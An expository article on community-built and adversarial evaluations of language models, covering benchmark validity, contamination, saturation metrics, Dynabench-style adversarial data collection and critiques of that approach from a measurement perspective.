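# Community-built evaluations of language models: purpose, design and validity

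## What community-built evaluations are and what they are for

A community-built evaluation is a test of language models whose content or judgements come from many contributors outside the organisation that runs it. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text users give it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Contributors may write the questions, try to provoke bad behaviour, vote on which of two replies is better, or run existing tests and send in the scores. Projects differ in whom they rely on, from a panel of physicists to anyone with a web browser, and in what their organisers want from contributors.

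### How a test works

*Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google DeepMind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), includes a question about a picture of a neon sign. The model must list the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The question is called an item, and its recorded answer, "green; yellow; white; blue; blue", is called the reference answer.

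A scoring rule then turns the reply into a mark. The usual rule is exact match, which gives the mark only if the reply is the same as the reference answer. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching and 40.7% used no other rule. Exact match is easy to apply and needs no judge, but it is crude. Under a strict version, a model that named all five colours correctly but put commas between them would get no mark.

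A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The score is most often accuracy, the percentage of items the model got right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

A benchmark's items are meant to measure an ability that nobody can observe directly. GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues use as their example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model gives short answers to grade-school word problems, and these are scored by exact match. Going from "87% on these word problems" to "good at multi-step reasoning" requires an inference, and Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that there is no general way to prove that this inference holds for a given benchmark.

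### Why a score can mislead

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model can therefore do well on AIME problems and still make mistakes with large numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

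Reliability has two meanings. For a test, it means that repeated or independent scoring agrees. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Careful people disagree, so the reference answer depends on who recorded it. For a model, reliability means that it succeeds every time. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of items right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four related items correctly on every repeat to get credit.

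Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. A model that saw the GSM8K problems and their solutions in training may simply recall the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real software projects, had a similar problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from OpenAI that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of those projects a model had seen in training.

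Saturation is the state in which leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues put a number on it. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, both as fractions, and divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

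Here $m$ is the adjusted number of items. An index near 1 means that the gap can't be distinguished from noise. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 96%. With $m = 100$, $R$ is about 0.38 and the index is about 0.86, which is in the paper's "high saturation" band. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 reached that band or the one above it.

The adjustment sets $m$ to the square root of the number of items, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. With the full item count, $m = 10{,}000$, the index in the example drops almost to zero, and the same benchmark counts as separating its leading models well. When Akhtar and colleagues used full item counts across their whole set, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking of benchmarks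 by saturation is therefore much more robust than the claim that about half are saturated.

The study found no difference in how long public and private test sets stayed useful, but only 4 of the 60 were private, too few to settle whether secrecy helps. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

### Who contributes, and what they supply

Paid crowdworkers, who do small tasks for money through an online marketplace, wrote SQuAD, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Volunteers work for credit or out of interest. For example, more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries built *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense in over 100 languages, in return for co-authorship of the paper. Subject experts write questions that need professional training, such as the problems in *CMT-Benchmark* (2025) on condensed matter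 theory, the physics of solids and liquids. Ordinary users take part by using a service. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own requests and choose between the replies of two unnamed models.

These groups overlap. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) acknowledges 101 contributors, including Peking University students who wrote and attacked questions as coursework. These students were somewhere between experts and laypeople.

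A test's content depends partly on who writes the items. Bowman and Dahl argue that experts drift towards the phenomena their own field studies, while crowdworkers given simple instructions tend to write repetitive, easy cases. *Global PIQA* adds that co-authors have more reason than paid annotators to write good questions. This is plausible, but it is an argument from incentives, made by people defending their own scheme.

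Communities contribute more than test items. Some people supply attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. In *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), trained analysts wrote posts meant to trick a hate-speech detector into misclassifying them. Visitors to LMArena supply votes. Contributors to Every Eval Ever, a shared database, supply test runs. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the database, which lists more than 22,000 model results in a common format because differences in settings and reporting otherwise make scores hard to compare. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, collects scores in a similar way through its Community Evals. On Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, anyone can supply a whole test by writing tasks and grouping them into a benchmark, and get a leaderboard of leading models (Aaron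 and Risdal, 2026, *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*).

### From the call to the correction

Most projects that collect items follow similar steps, though not always in the same order. Organisers begin with a call for contributions. *Global PIQA* recruited contributors through online communities, grassroots language-technology groups, social media and personal contacts, and sent them all the same guidelines.

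*Global PIQA* required each group of contributors to write at least 100 items, each with a prompt, a correct solution and an incorrect solution that was as similar as possible to the correct one without being arguably right. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted everything without a language model. Two of the groups that let a model write first drafts reported keeping 14.6% and 22.0% of those drafts after their own filtering.

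Some projects then check draft questions against models. *CMT-Benchmark* used a shared spreadsheet to run each draft problem through four models, and revised the problems to make them harder. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026). The organisers of *Global PIQA* read the items in English translation and dropped those that looked trivial, but did not reject items because models could answer them.

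In *CMT-Benchmark*, a second author checked each problem and its solution only after every model tested had failed the problem. If a reference answer is wrong, every model will be marked as failing, including any that solved the problem, so these errors are likely to be concentrated among the problems sent for review.

Organisers decide how much of an evaluation to publish. *Global PIQA* received about 29,100 items and published an official set of 100 for each of 136 language varieties, giving priority to items with local content. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private so that developers could not train on them.

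The last step is correction, which may start before release and should continue after it. *Global PIQA* reports that another review of the official set, meant to fix its English translations, also led to changes in 7.3% of the items in the original language. A native speaker had already written or checked every one of those items. Some of the changes were presumably small, but the figure is a reason not to rely on a single check.

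### Why organisers open a test to outsiders

People who build community evaluations most readily cite coverage as their reason. Most multilingual tests are translations from English, and a laboratory is unlikely to employ speakers of 100 languages who know the local recipes, holidays and household tools. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, describes a campaign by Cohere for AI in which language communities looked for digitised exam questions from their own countries. BIG-bench had sought breadth across abilities rather than languages. Community-built evaluations can uncover large gaps in performance. On the translated part of *Global PIQA*, even the best proprietary model showed a 68% gap in accuracy between its best and worst languages.

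Organisers also want harder questions because popular tests have become saturated. Chatbots were scoring above 90% on those tests when GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to the University of Sydney.

A third motive is independence from developers, who have an interest in high scores. The US standards agency NIST runs a programme that collects original datasets from outside providers and uses them for blind tests of models. But outside contributions do not by themselves make a test independent. Google owns Kaggle and produced Humanity's First Exam, which ranks Google's own Gemini models alongside their competitors.

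Community-built evaluations can also give early warning, because users come across failures that no tester thought to look for. Kelly and colleagues began their list of categories with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. Google has since made the search for such failures a public contest. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the contest runs until 15 December 2026 and offers $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise for everyday questions that models still get wrong.

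Besides better data, some advocates want the people affected by these systems to have a say in what is tested. The Brown University Data Science Institute (2025) argued that community-driven evaluation is the best way to learn where language models are useful and whether a community should use them at all. An ordinary leaderboard cannot answer the second question because it is built on the assumption that one of the listed models will be used.

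These aims conflict. Suppose contributors write 1,000 word problems, 50 of which involve converting units. A model solves 950 of the 1,000, and 40 of its 50 failures are unit conversions. If the organisers keep only the failures, a practice known as adversarial filtering, the model scores zero on the resulting benchmark. Unit conversion, 5% of the original pool, now makes up 80% of the test, and most of what the model can do is no longer tested. Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering because it can remove skills from the test that the task requires but the model already has. Kiela and colleagues think the worst case matters more than the average one where systems do critical work. That may be so, but estimating how often a model succeeds still requires a fair sample of questions, which the hardest ones do not provide.

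Other aims conflict too. Questions full of local detail widen coverage but make it hard to compare one language with another, so *Global PIQA* includes a second set, written with as little local content as possible and then translated. Keeping items private guards against contamination, but outsiders cannot check them. Kelly and colleagues admitted a question only if a failure on it would look absurd, which suits an early warning but makes the collection less like the questions people ordinarily ask.

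Which aim should give way depends on what one thinks the exercise is for, and there are four main views. The first is that contributors should find failures so that developers can repair them and build stronger models. The second is that a test is a measuring instrument, and contributors should help it represent an ability accurately, including the easy parts. The third is a security view, in which members of the public stand in for attackers. It draws on red-teaming, which NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, describes as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities. Some organisers have opened red-teaming to the public as live events. The fourth is that users and communities should have the authority to decide what counts as a good answer.

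## The case for evaluating models by trying to make them fail

When researchers released GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, in 2018, they thought existing methods could not solve it. Models saturated it within a year but still got simple examples wrong. Kiela and colleagues blamed the tests, which contained regularities that a model could exploit without having the ability being tested.

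Natural language inference was one of the worst cases. In this task a model reads a context and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the context, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nobody can do this properly without reading the context, but when Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained a model on hypotheses alone, it scored 71.8% on SNLI, a standard inference benchmark where guessing would give about 33%. A model that read both sentences scored 92.6%, so much of that score could be reached without doing any inference.

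Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) compares a fixed benchmark to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and proposes something more like an oral exam, with probing questions that the student can't anticipate. It also proposes measuring a model's quality by how often it errs when it interacts with people.

There is good recent evidence for testing models with people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. However, these participants wanted help and were not trying to make the models fail, so the case for testing models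 with attackers needs further support.

### The worst-case argument

Accuracy on a random sample gives every item the same weight, so mistakes on something rare hardly change the score. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, use negation as an example. Words like "not" are infrequent enough that a system can ignore them without lowering its average score much, but it will then get some sentences exactly backwards.

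Rare mistakes are also expensive to find by sampling. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, a workshop paper from 2011, consider a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. Suppose it is exactly one in 1,000, and the filter errs on 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. To find a single hateful page that got through, a reviewer checking pages at random has to read about 20,000:

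$$20{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 1$$

The reviewer will also see about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter flagged. The filter misses about 50,000 hateful pages in every billion, and a single advertisement on one of them can embarrass a company.

Sampling also assumes that nobody is choosing the inputs. Ettinger and colleagues expected users to attack any released system for fun. Once one user finds an input that makes the system fail, others can copy it, so a failure that was one in a million during testing may become common in use. For public systems, this seems to me the most persuasive part of the argument, and it is close to Kiela and colleagues' reason for caring more about the worst case than the average.

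The argument for trying to make a model fail is weaker when only a few cooperative people use it for routine work. Even with a public system, evaluators learn little from finding a failure, because there is nearly always one to find. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) used a program to rewrite 45 starting prompts until a small language model failed, and every prompt led to a confirmed failure. Models can still differ in how much work it takes to find a failure.

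### Early attempts

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to submit pages that the filter would misjudge. In the first design, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The second showed them the result immediately, and they mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, since those were easier to find. Some submitted random addresses and insisted that the filter was wrong. The final design made finding missed hate speech a separate task and paid more for errors the filter had made with higher confidence, up to 50 cents each.

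With this design, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error in the hate-speech filter, against 9% of pages in a conventional sample that deliberately included many uncertain cases. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the filter had rated the page harmless with 100% confidence. The 27% measures how often workers succeeded in finding errors, not the filter's overall error rate, because they were looking for errors and could see the filter's verdict before they submitted a page.

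In 2017 Ettinger and colleagues borrowed the format of a computer-security contest for a research competition called Build It Break It, The Language Edition. "Builders" supplied systems that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. "Breakers" took a sentence and changed it slightly, for instance from "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", where a crude system might take "mad" as a complaint. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. Each breaking team $j$ then received a score:

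$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\frac{b_{ij}}{n_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of systems, $a_i$ is system $i$'s accuracy on ordinary data, $n_j$ is the number of pairs the team submitted, and $b_{ij}$ is the number of those pairs that broke system $i$. A team therefore earned more for breaking a more accurate system.

Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six systems. But a system that got both sentences wrong counted as unbroken, so the measure could make a poor system look better than it was. The system with the lowest overall score on the test sentences broke less often than the system ranked fourth. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check them in future.

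### A round on Dynabench

In September 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a website where contributors write test items and immediately see whether the target model fails on them. It opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The inference task started from data that Nie and colleagues had collected through Mechanical Turk, and their procedure is the clearest example of a round of data collection.

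A contributor receives a context and a target label, and has to write a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model will get wrong. In one example, the context was a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name, and the target label was "definitely correct". The contributor wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and the model answered "neither". If the model had been right, the contributor would have tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

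The contributor then suggests why the model went wrong, in this case that "believed" made the statement look ambiguous. Two other people check the label, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. If the checkers do not confirm the contributor's label, the organisers discard or correct the item.

At the end of the round, the organisers build a test set from confirmed failures only. The training set also includes items that the model got right. Some contributors' items go only into the test set, so a model cannot do better on those items by learning their writers' habits during training. The organisers then train a new model on the training set and earlier data, and this model becomes the target for the next round.

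Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, the first against BERT, a language model from 2018, and the other two against groups of RoBERTa models, which are stronger. Confirmed errors fell from 18.33% of examples in the first round to 8.07% in the second. They rose to 8.60% in the third round, which added fiction, news and other material, but the rate on Wikipedia passages continued to fall, to 6.92%. The average number of tries per context rose from 3.4 in the first round to 7.4 on the third round's Wikipedia passages. These figures suggest that the models became harder to fool, provided the contributors were about equally good throughout.

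The retraining helped with some skills more than others. On stress tests written by other researchers, adding the new data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Accuracy on negation rose only from 61.9% to 62.2% on one version of the test and did not change on the other. Contributors had relied heavily on numbers, which appeared in 38% of a sample of first-round items. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining may mostly fix the weaknesses that contributors happen to target.

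### "Beat the AI" and questions that people can answer

Dynabench's question-answering task grew out of an experiment by Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then picked out its own answer, and a program compared the two by word overlap, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the worker's answer, and $R$ is the share of the worker's words that appear in the model's. A score above 40% counted as a win for the model. If the worker highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", then $P = 2/3$, $R = 1$ and the score was 80%, so the worker had to try again.

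The researchers repeated the exercise with three target models and collected 12,000 questions against each. Workers beat BiDAF, the weakest model, 59.4% of the time, compared with 47.1% for BERT and 44.0% for RoBERTa. Three more people tried to answer each test question, and the researchers dropped the question if none of them matched the original answer.

Questions written to fool stronger models were also harder for people. On the test set, a randomly chosen human checker scored an F1 of 78.5% on questions written to fool BiDAF but 73.7% on those written to fool RoBERTa. This complicates the case for adversarial evaluation, which began with models failing at simple things. An adversarial question is supposed to fool models and not people, and someone has to check that it does. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compared human and model answers on several adversarial sets and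 found that one, Bamboogle, was easier for the models.

### The validated model error rate

Dynabench's main statistic is the validated model error rate, the number of model errors that other people have confirmed divided by the total number of examples. Kiela and colleagues reported it for the first four tasks:

| Task | Validated model error rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |
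| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Natural language inference | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |

They took these rates as proof that language processing was "far from solved", but warned against comparing tasks because the target models and interfaces differed. The contributors differed too. The hate-speech task used trained analysts who received feedback throughout, while the inference data came mostly from crowdworkers. The 43.90% rate may therefore reflect better attackers rather than a worse model.

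Dynabench's 33.24% error rate for inference is also hard to reconcile with the overall confirmed error rate of 9.52% that Nie and colleagues reported. Their published sets contain 169,265 examples, which would be nearly all of the 170,294 in Dynabench's total. The thousand or so new examples could not have raised the rate that far even if every one had been a confirmed error. The two groups must have counted differently, and Kiela and colleagues do not explain how.

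The error rate depends heavily on which attempts count as examples. If a contributor fools a model on the fourth try, the rate is 25% when all four tries count and 100% when only the last one does. The rate is therefore most useful for tracking one task across rounds under fixed rules. It does not estimate how often ordinary users will see a mistake.

### Costs, badges and rankings

Adversarial items cost more because many attempts fail and people have to check the rest. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of creating and validating an example at about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI (a later and broader inference benchmark) and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. *Beat the AI* cost about $27,000 for 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each, although only the validation and test questions were checked for answerability.

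Costs should rise as models improve, because contributors will need more attempts to make them fail. Kiela and colleagues called the extra expense a "research bet" that adversarial examples would be worth more and lead to longer-lasting benchmarks.

They also hoped that some people would do the work for enjoyment. Dynabench ranked its users by their success at breaking models, and its developers planned badges and other game-like features. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public contest on the platform to find prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures, offered a leaderboard and opportunities to publish. Such rewards can attract people a laboratory would not have hired. But ranking contributors by the number of failures they find also encourages them to look for whatever is easiest to break, as the workers on *Beat the Machine* did.

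### The objections, and how well the answers hold up

Kiela and colleagues raised most of the obvious objections themselves. They agreed that people trying to fool a model may write unnatural text. In the sentiment task, they gave some contributors a sentence from a real review to edit, and the results were more varied than sentences written from scratch. They also recommended testing models on ordinary data as well as adversarial data. This is sensible, but in recommending it they conceded a good deal to Bowman and Dahl's objection to tests made only of examples that models get wrong.

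Another worry is that old weaknesses will return while contributors concentrate on the newest one and developers fix it. The proposed remedy is to keep the tests from every round and run new models on all of them, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. Programmers keep old software tests for the same reason. This should catch weaknesses that return, but only if somebody has already found them.

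A test built from one model's failures will also depend on that model. In the third round of Adversarial NLI, which contributors wrote against RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on the first two rounds scored 20.4%. BERT, trained on the same two rounds, scored 33.4%, about what guessing would give. RoBERTa was the better model on ordinary inference benchmarks, so its lower score here is probably due largely to its being the target. Kiela and colleagues thought that Adversarial NLI showed no dramatic differences between models, but these scores give more reason for concern than that. They also suggested using several different models as targets.

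The paper says there is no way to account for models that do not exist yet. It assumes that a group of reasonably good current models will have similar weaknesses. Bartolo and colleagues provide some support for this, but their evidence is about training, and data that is good for training can still make an unfair test. They found that training RoBERTa on data collected against BiDAF, a much weaker model, helped it with the questions it had been failing almost as much as training it on data collected against RoBERTa itself.

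Changing the test also makes scores hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues pointed out that machine-translation researchers already use a new test each year and accept that scores from different years aren't comparable. By 2022, adding a new dataset to Dynabench could trigger an automatic evaluation of every model that users had uploaded (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022, *Dynatask*). This makes scores comparable again for uploaded models, but not for models that developers keep private.

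Meta AI had claimed at the launch that the process "cannot saturate". That holds only while contributors can still find failures and someone will pay what it costs to find them. The design also lacked a good way to judge long answers, which matters more now that models write them. The first tasks asked for a label or a phrase from a passage, so it was fairly easy to tell when a model was wrong. For tasks with longer answers, Kiela and colleagues could only suggest turning them into multiple choice or asking contributors whether an answer was good enough.

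### What became of the platform

Facebook AI (2021) let outside researchers add their own tasks to Dynabench a year after its launch. Adding a task had previously taken months of programming, but now it took only a short configuration file. By 2022 the platform had 24 tasks, 5,595 crowdworkers and 559,229 examples, as Thrush and colleagues reported. Not all of this activity involved attacks. A large translation contest used the site to test models and host its leaderboard but collected no data there. BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, used it to host submissions (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

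Facebook handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, and MLCommons later merged it with a project on data quality. In 2025 the working group's page, *Data-centric ML*, still promoted adversarial data collection by people with models in the loop. It also listed a sustainable funding model among its goals, so funding was evidently still unsettled.

The phrase "dynamic benchmark" has also acquired a meaning that doesn't require anyone to attack a model. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) uses it for tests that keep adding new items so that models can't have seen them in training.

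The older idea has since been automated. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other systems that act in an environment, calls Dynabench "the clearest precedent" for evaluators that search for weaknesses and turn them into new test cases. Khandelwal replaced both the human attackers and the human checkers. Three judge models decide whether a failure is real, and another decides close cases. This is cheaper than paying people, but because the judges are also models, they may make the same mistakes as the model being tested.

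## The case for evaluation as measurement

Bowman and Dahl point out that if a model makes any mistakes, anyone can build a benchmark it fails by including only the items it gets wrong. In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman argues against collecting test items adversarially, using the example of a reading test made up only of items that one competent reader gets wrong. That reader would score 0%, but nobody would conclude from the score that they can't read.

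On the measurement view, a test exists to support a conclusion about an ability, such as "this model understands news articles better than that one". A test's difficulty alone doesn't support such a conclusion. Bowman and Dahl agreed with the complaint behind Dynabench that unreliable models were scoring near the maximum on standard benchmarks. But they thought that collecting examples that current models get wrong hid the problem. This guarantees that those models will score badly, so the benchmark no longer looks broken, even if it is no better a sample of the task.

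They claim that collecting failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A large and careful sample of a task can separate two models even if neither influenced the choice of items, so collecting failures isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because the items a model fails may be odd, rare or wrongly labelled, and they leave out whatever the model already does well. For example, if the target model handled dates perfectly, the benchmark would not test dates, and a later model that is very bad with them would lose no points.

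This creates a bad incentive. A new model can top such a leaderboard by making fewer errors than the target model or by making different ones, since the test leaves out the items that would expose its new errors. Bowman and Dahl describe how a developer might do this on purpose, by training a model only on data that the target never saw, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less. The resulting model would be "different without being better". They give no example of anyone doing this, but a model could get the same advantage by accident, as BERT apparently did over RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI.

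Bowman also worries that researchers will understate the state of the art if they present low scores as measures of what models can do. Companies that run these models will notice, and may then ignore researchers' other warnings. Governments may also start preparing too late for the effects of systems that work very well.

Neither work rejects attacks altogether. Bowman thinks adversarial collection is promising for producing training data and analysing how models behave. Bowman and Dahl also see a use for competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Every system in such a competition faces its own attackers, and the result measures effort, so no model is disadvantaged by having been the target.

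### Four criteria

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a benchmark, beginning with validity. If one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. At a minimum, the items should cover the range of language people use in the domain and plausibly test each skill the task requires. They should also be free enough of accidental clues that a model can't approach human scores without those skills. The natural language inference benchmark that a model could largely solve without reading the context fails this last requirement.

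A clear gain on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other valid test of the same task, and researchers can check whether it does. Using real users' questions doesn't guarantee validity, because people ask a product only what they think it can answer.

The second criterion is reliable annotation. Repeated labelling catches careless mistakes, and a pilot study catches unclear instructions. Legitimate disagreement is harder to deal with. When annotators disagree, a model can learn from the training data which answer most of them choose, while a person answers according to their own reading. The model may then score above every individual person without understanding the text any better. This is a real possibility for the inference benchmarks of the time, since earlier research had found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several of them.

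The third criterion, statistical power, is the ability to detect real differences between models. The fourth is that a benchmark should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them. Ordinary benchmarks can do the reverse, because text from crowdworkers and the web contains stereotypes, and a model that relies on them may get more items right.

No list of biases will suit every country. Caste affects hiring in India and sometimes in the United States, where a tester could easily overlook it. Bowman and Dahl therefore recommend separate bias tests alongside the main score. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, already required one, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE results left out the bias result. The bias criterion also fits the measurement view less well than the others, because it concerns what a benchmark encourages developers to build. A test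 could measure reading ability accurately without meeting it.

### What small differences cost

Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% cuts errors by 5%, from 20% to 19%. Raising it from 98% to 98.1% also cuts errors by 5%, from 2% to 1.9%, but Bowman and Dahl say that detecting this second improvement takes about a hundred times as much test data.

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives a smaller factor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level, each model must answer about

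$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

items, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. This comes to about 24,600 items for the first improvement and 300,000 for the second, or 12 times as many. The gap is ten times smaller and the formula squares it, which accounts for the factor of a hundred. But scores near 100% also vary less by chance, and this cancels most of the increase. Testing both models on the same items reduces the numbers further, which is presumably why Bowman and Dahl think a few thousand items are enough for the first comparison.

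Even a factor of 12 is expensive. They estimate that a dataset of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour, even with optimistic assumptions about how fast people work. For comparison, public estimates put the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at more than $10 million.

Bowman and Dahl say that benchmarks must become much harder, much larger, or both. However, organisers can't make a sample harder and keep it representative of the same task. If current models already do well on most of the task, they will also do well on most of a representative sample, so the organisers must pay for more items or choose a harder task. Adversarial collection is attractive partly because it avoids this expense.

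Bowman later advised building hard tests "the slow, simple way". The organisers decide which aspects of language are worth studying, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample of them, and check every item thoroughly. Bowman accepts that these tests may be small. They no longer need a large training set, because models now learn most of what they need during pretraining.

### Construct validity

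In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue that a good score on a benchmark can't establish an ability as general as "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because a benchmark is a finite collection that somebody chose. They compare benchmarks that claim to measure such abilities to a museum Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They accept that such benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

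In psychology, a construct is a trait or ability that nobody can measure directly, and construct validity is how well a test measures it.

A written driving test has what psychologists call face validity as a measure of safe driving, because questions about road signs look relevant. But it has poor content validity, because it leaves out steering and braking. It has predictive validity if people who score well go on to have fewer accidents. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other driving tests, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with the results of a test of something else, such as vocabulary. Without discriminant validity, the written test may mostly measure how well people read.

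Language-model benchmarks have the same difficulties. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects, and people have cited a score of 87% on it as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) objects that the questions don't test reasoning. A model might answer many of them from memory, and the score doesn't show how many.

An evaluation can also go wrong before anyone writes a question. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a sequence that begins with a loose background concept, such as mathematical ability. Researchers should define the concept explicitly, build a test to fit the definition, and only then collect scores. A team that goes straight from the loose concept to the test has no definition to check the test against.

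Theorists disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours an account in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs, so researchers check whether scores correlate as the theory predicts. In a rival account, which the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed in 1989, researchers examine the evidence and assumptions behind a particular use of a score. Messick's account is easier to apply to a single benchmark, because the same score can justify one conclusion but not another.

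### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark papers handle all this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen out articles that did not test model abilities, and 522 remained. Reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445.

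Twenty-nine experts reviewed the articles, answering 21 questions about each one's benchmark: what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. The team obtained a second review for 46 randomly chosen articles. Average agreement between reviews was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages below are best read as estimates.

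Although 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. At least 27% relied partly on data that happened to be available. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most of these papers did not address statistical power.

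The review ends with eight recommendations, which Bean and colleagues try out on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | States that it covers informal reasoning with basic arithmetic |
| Measure only that ability | Also requires reading and calculation; its creators gave their own model a calculator |
| Use representative items | Varied problems, but no reworded versions |
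| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a concern, since the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs private items; models did worse on new problems of the same type |
| Use statistics to compare models | Reports several runs and how much they varied |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis; later researchers did this and used it to improve models |
| Justify the validity claim | Explains its advantages over older sets, but not how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

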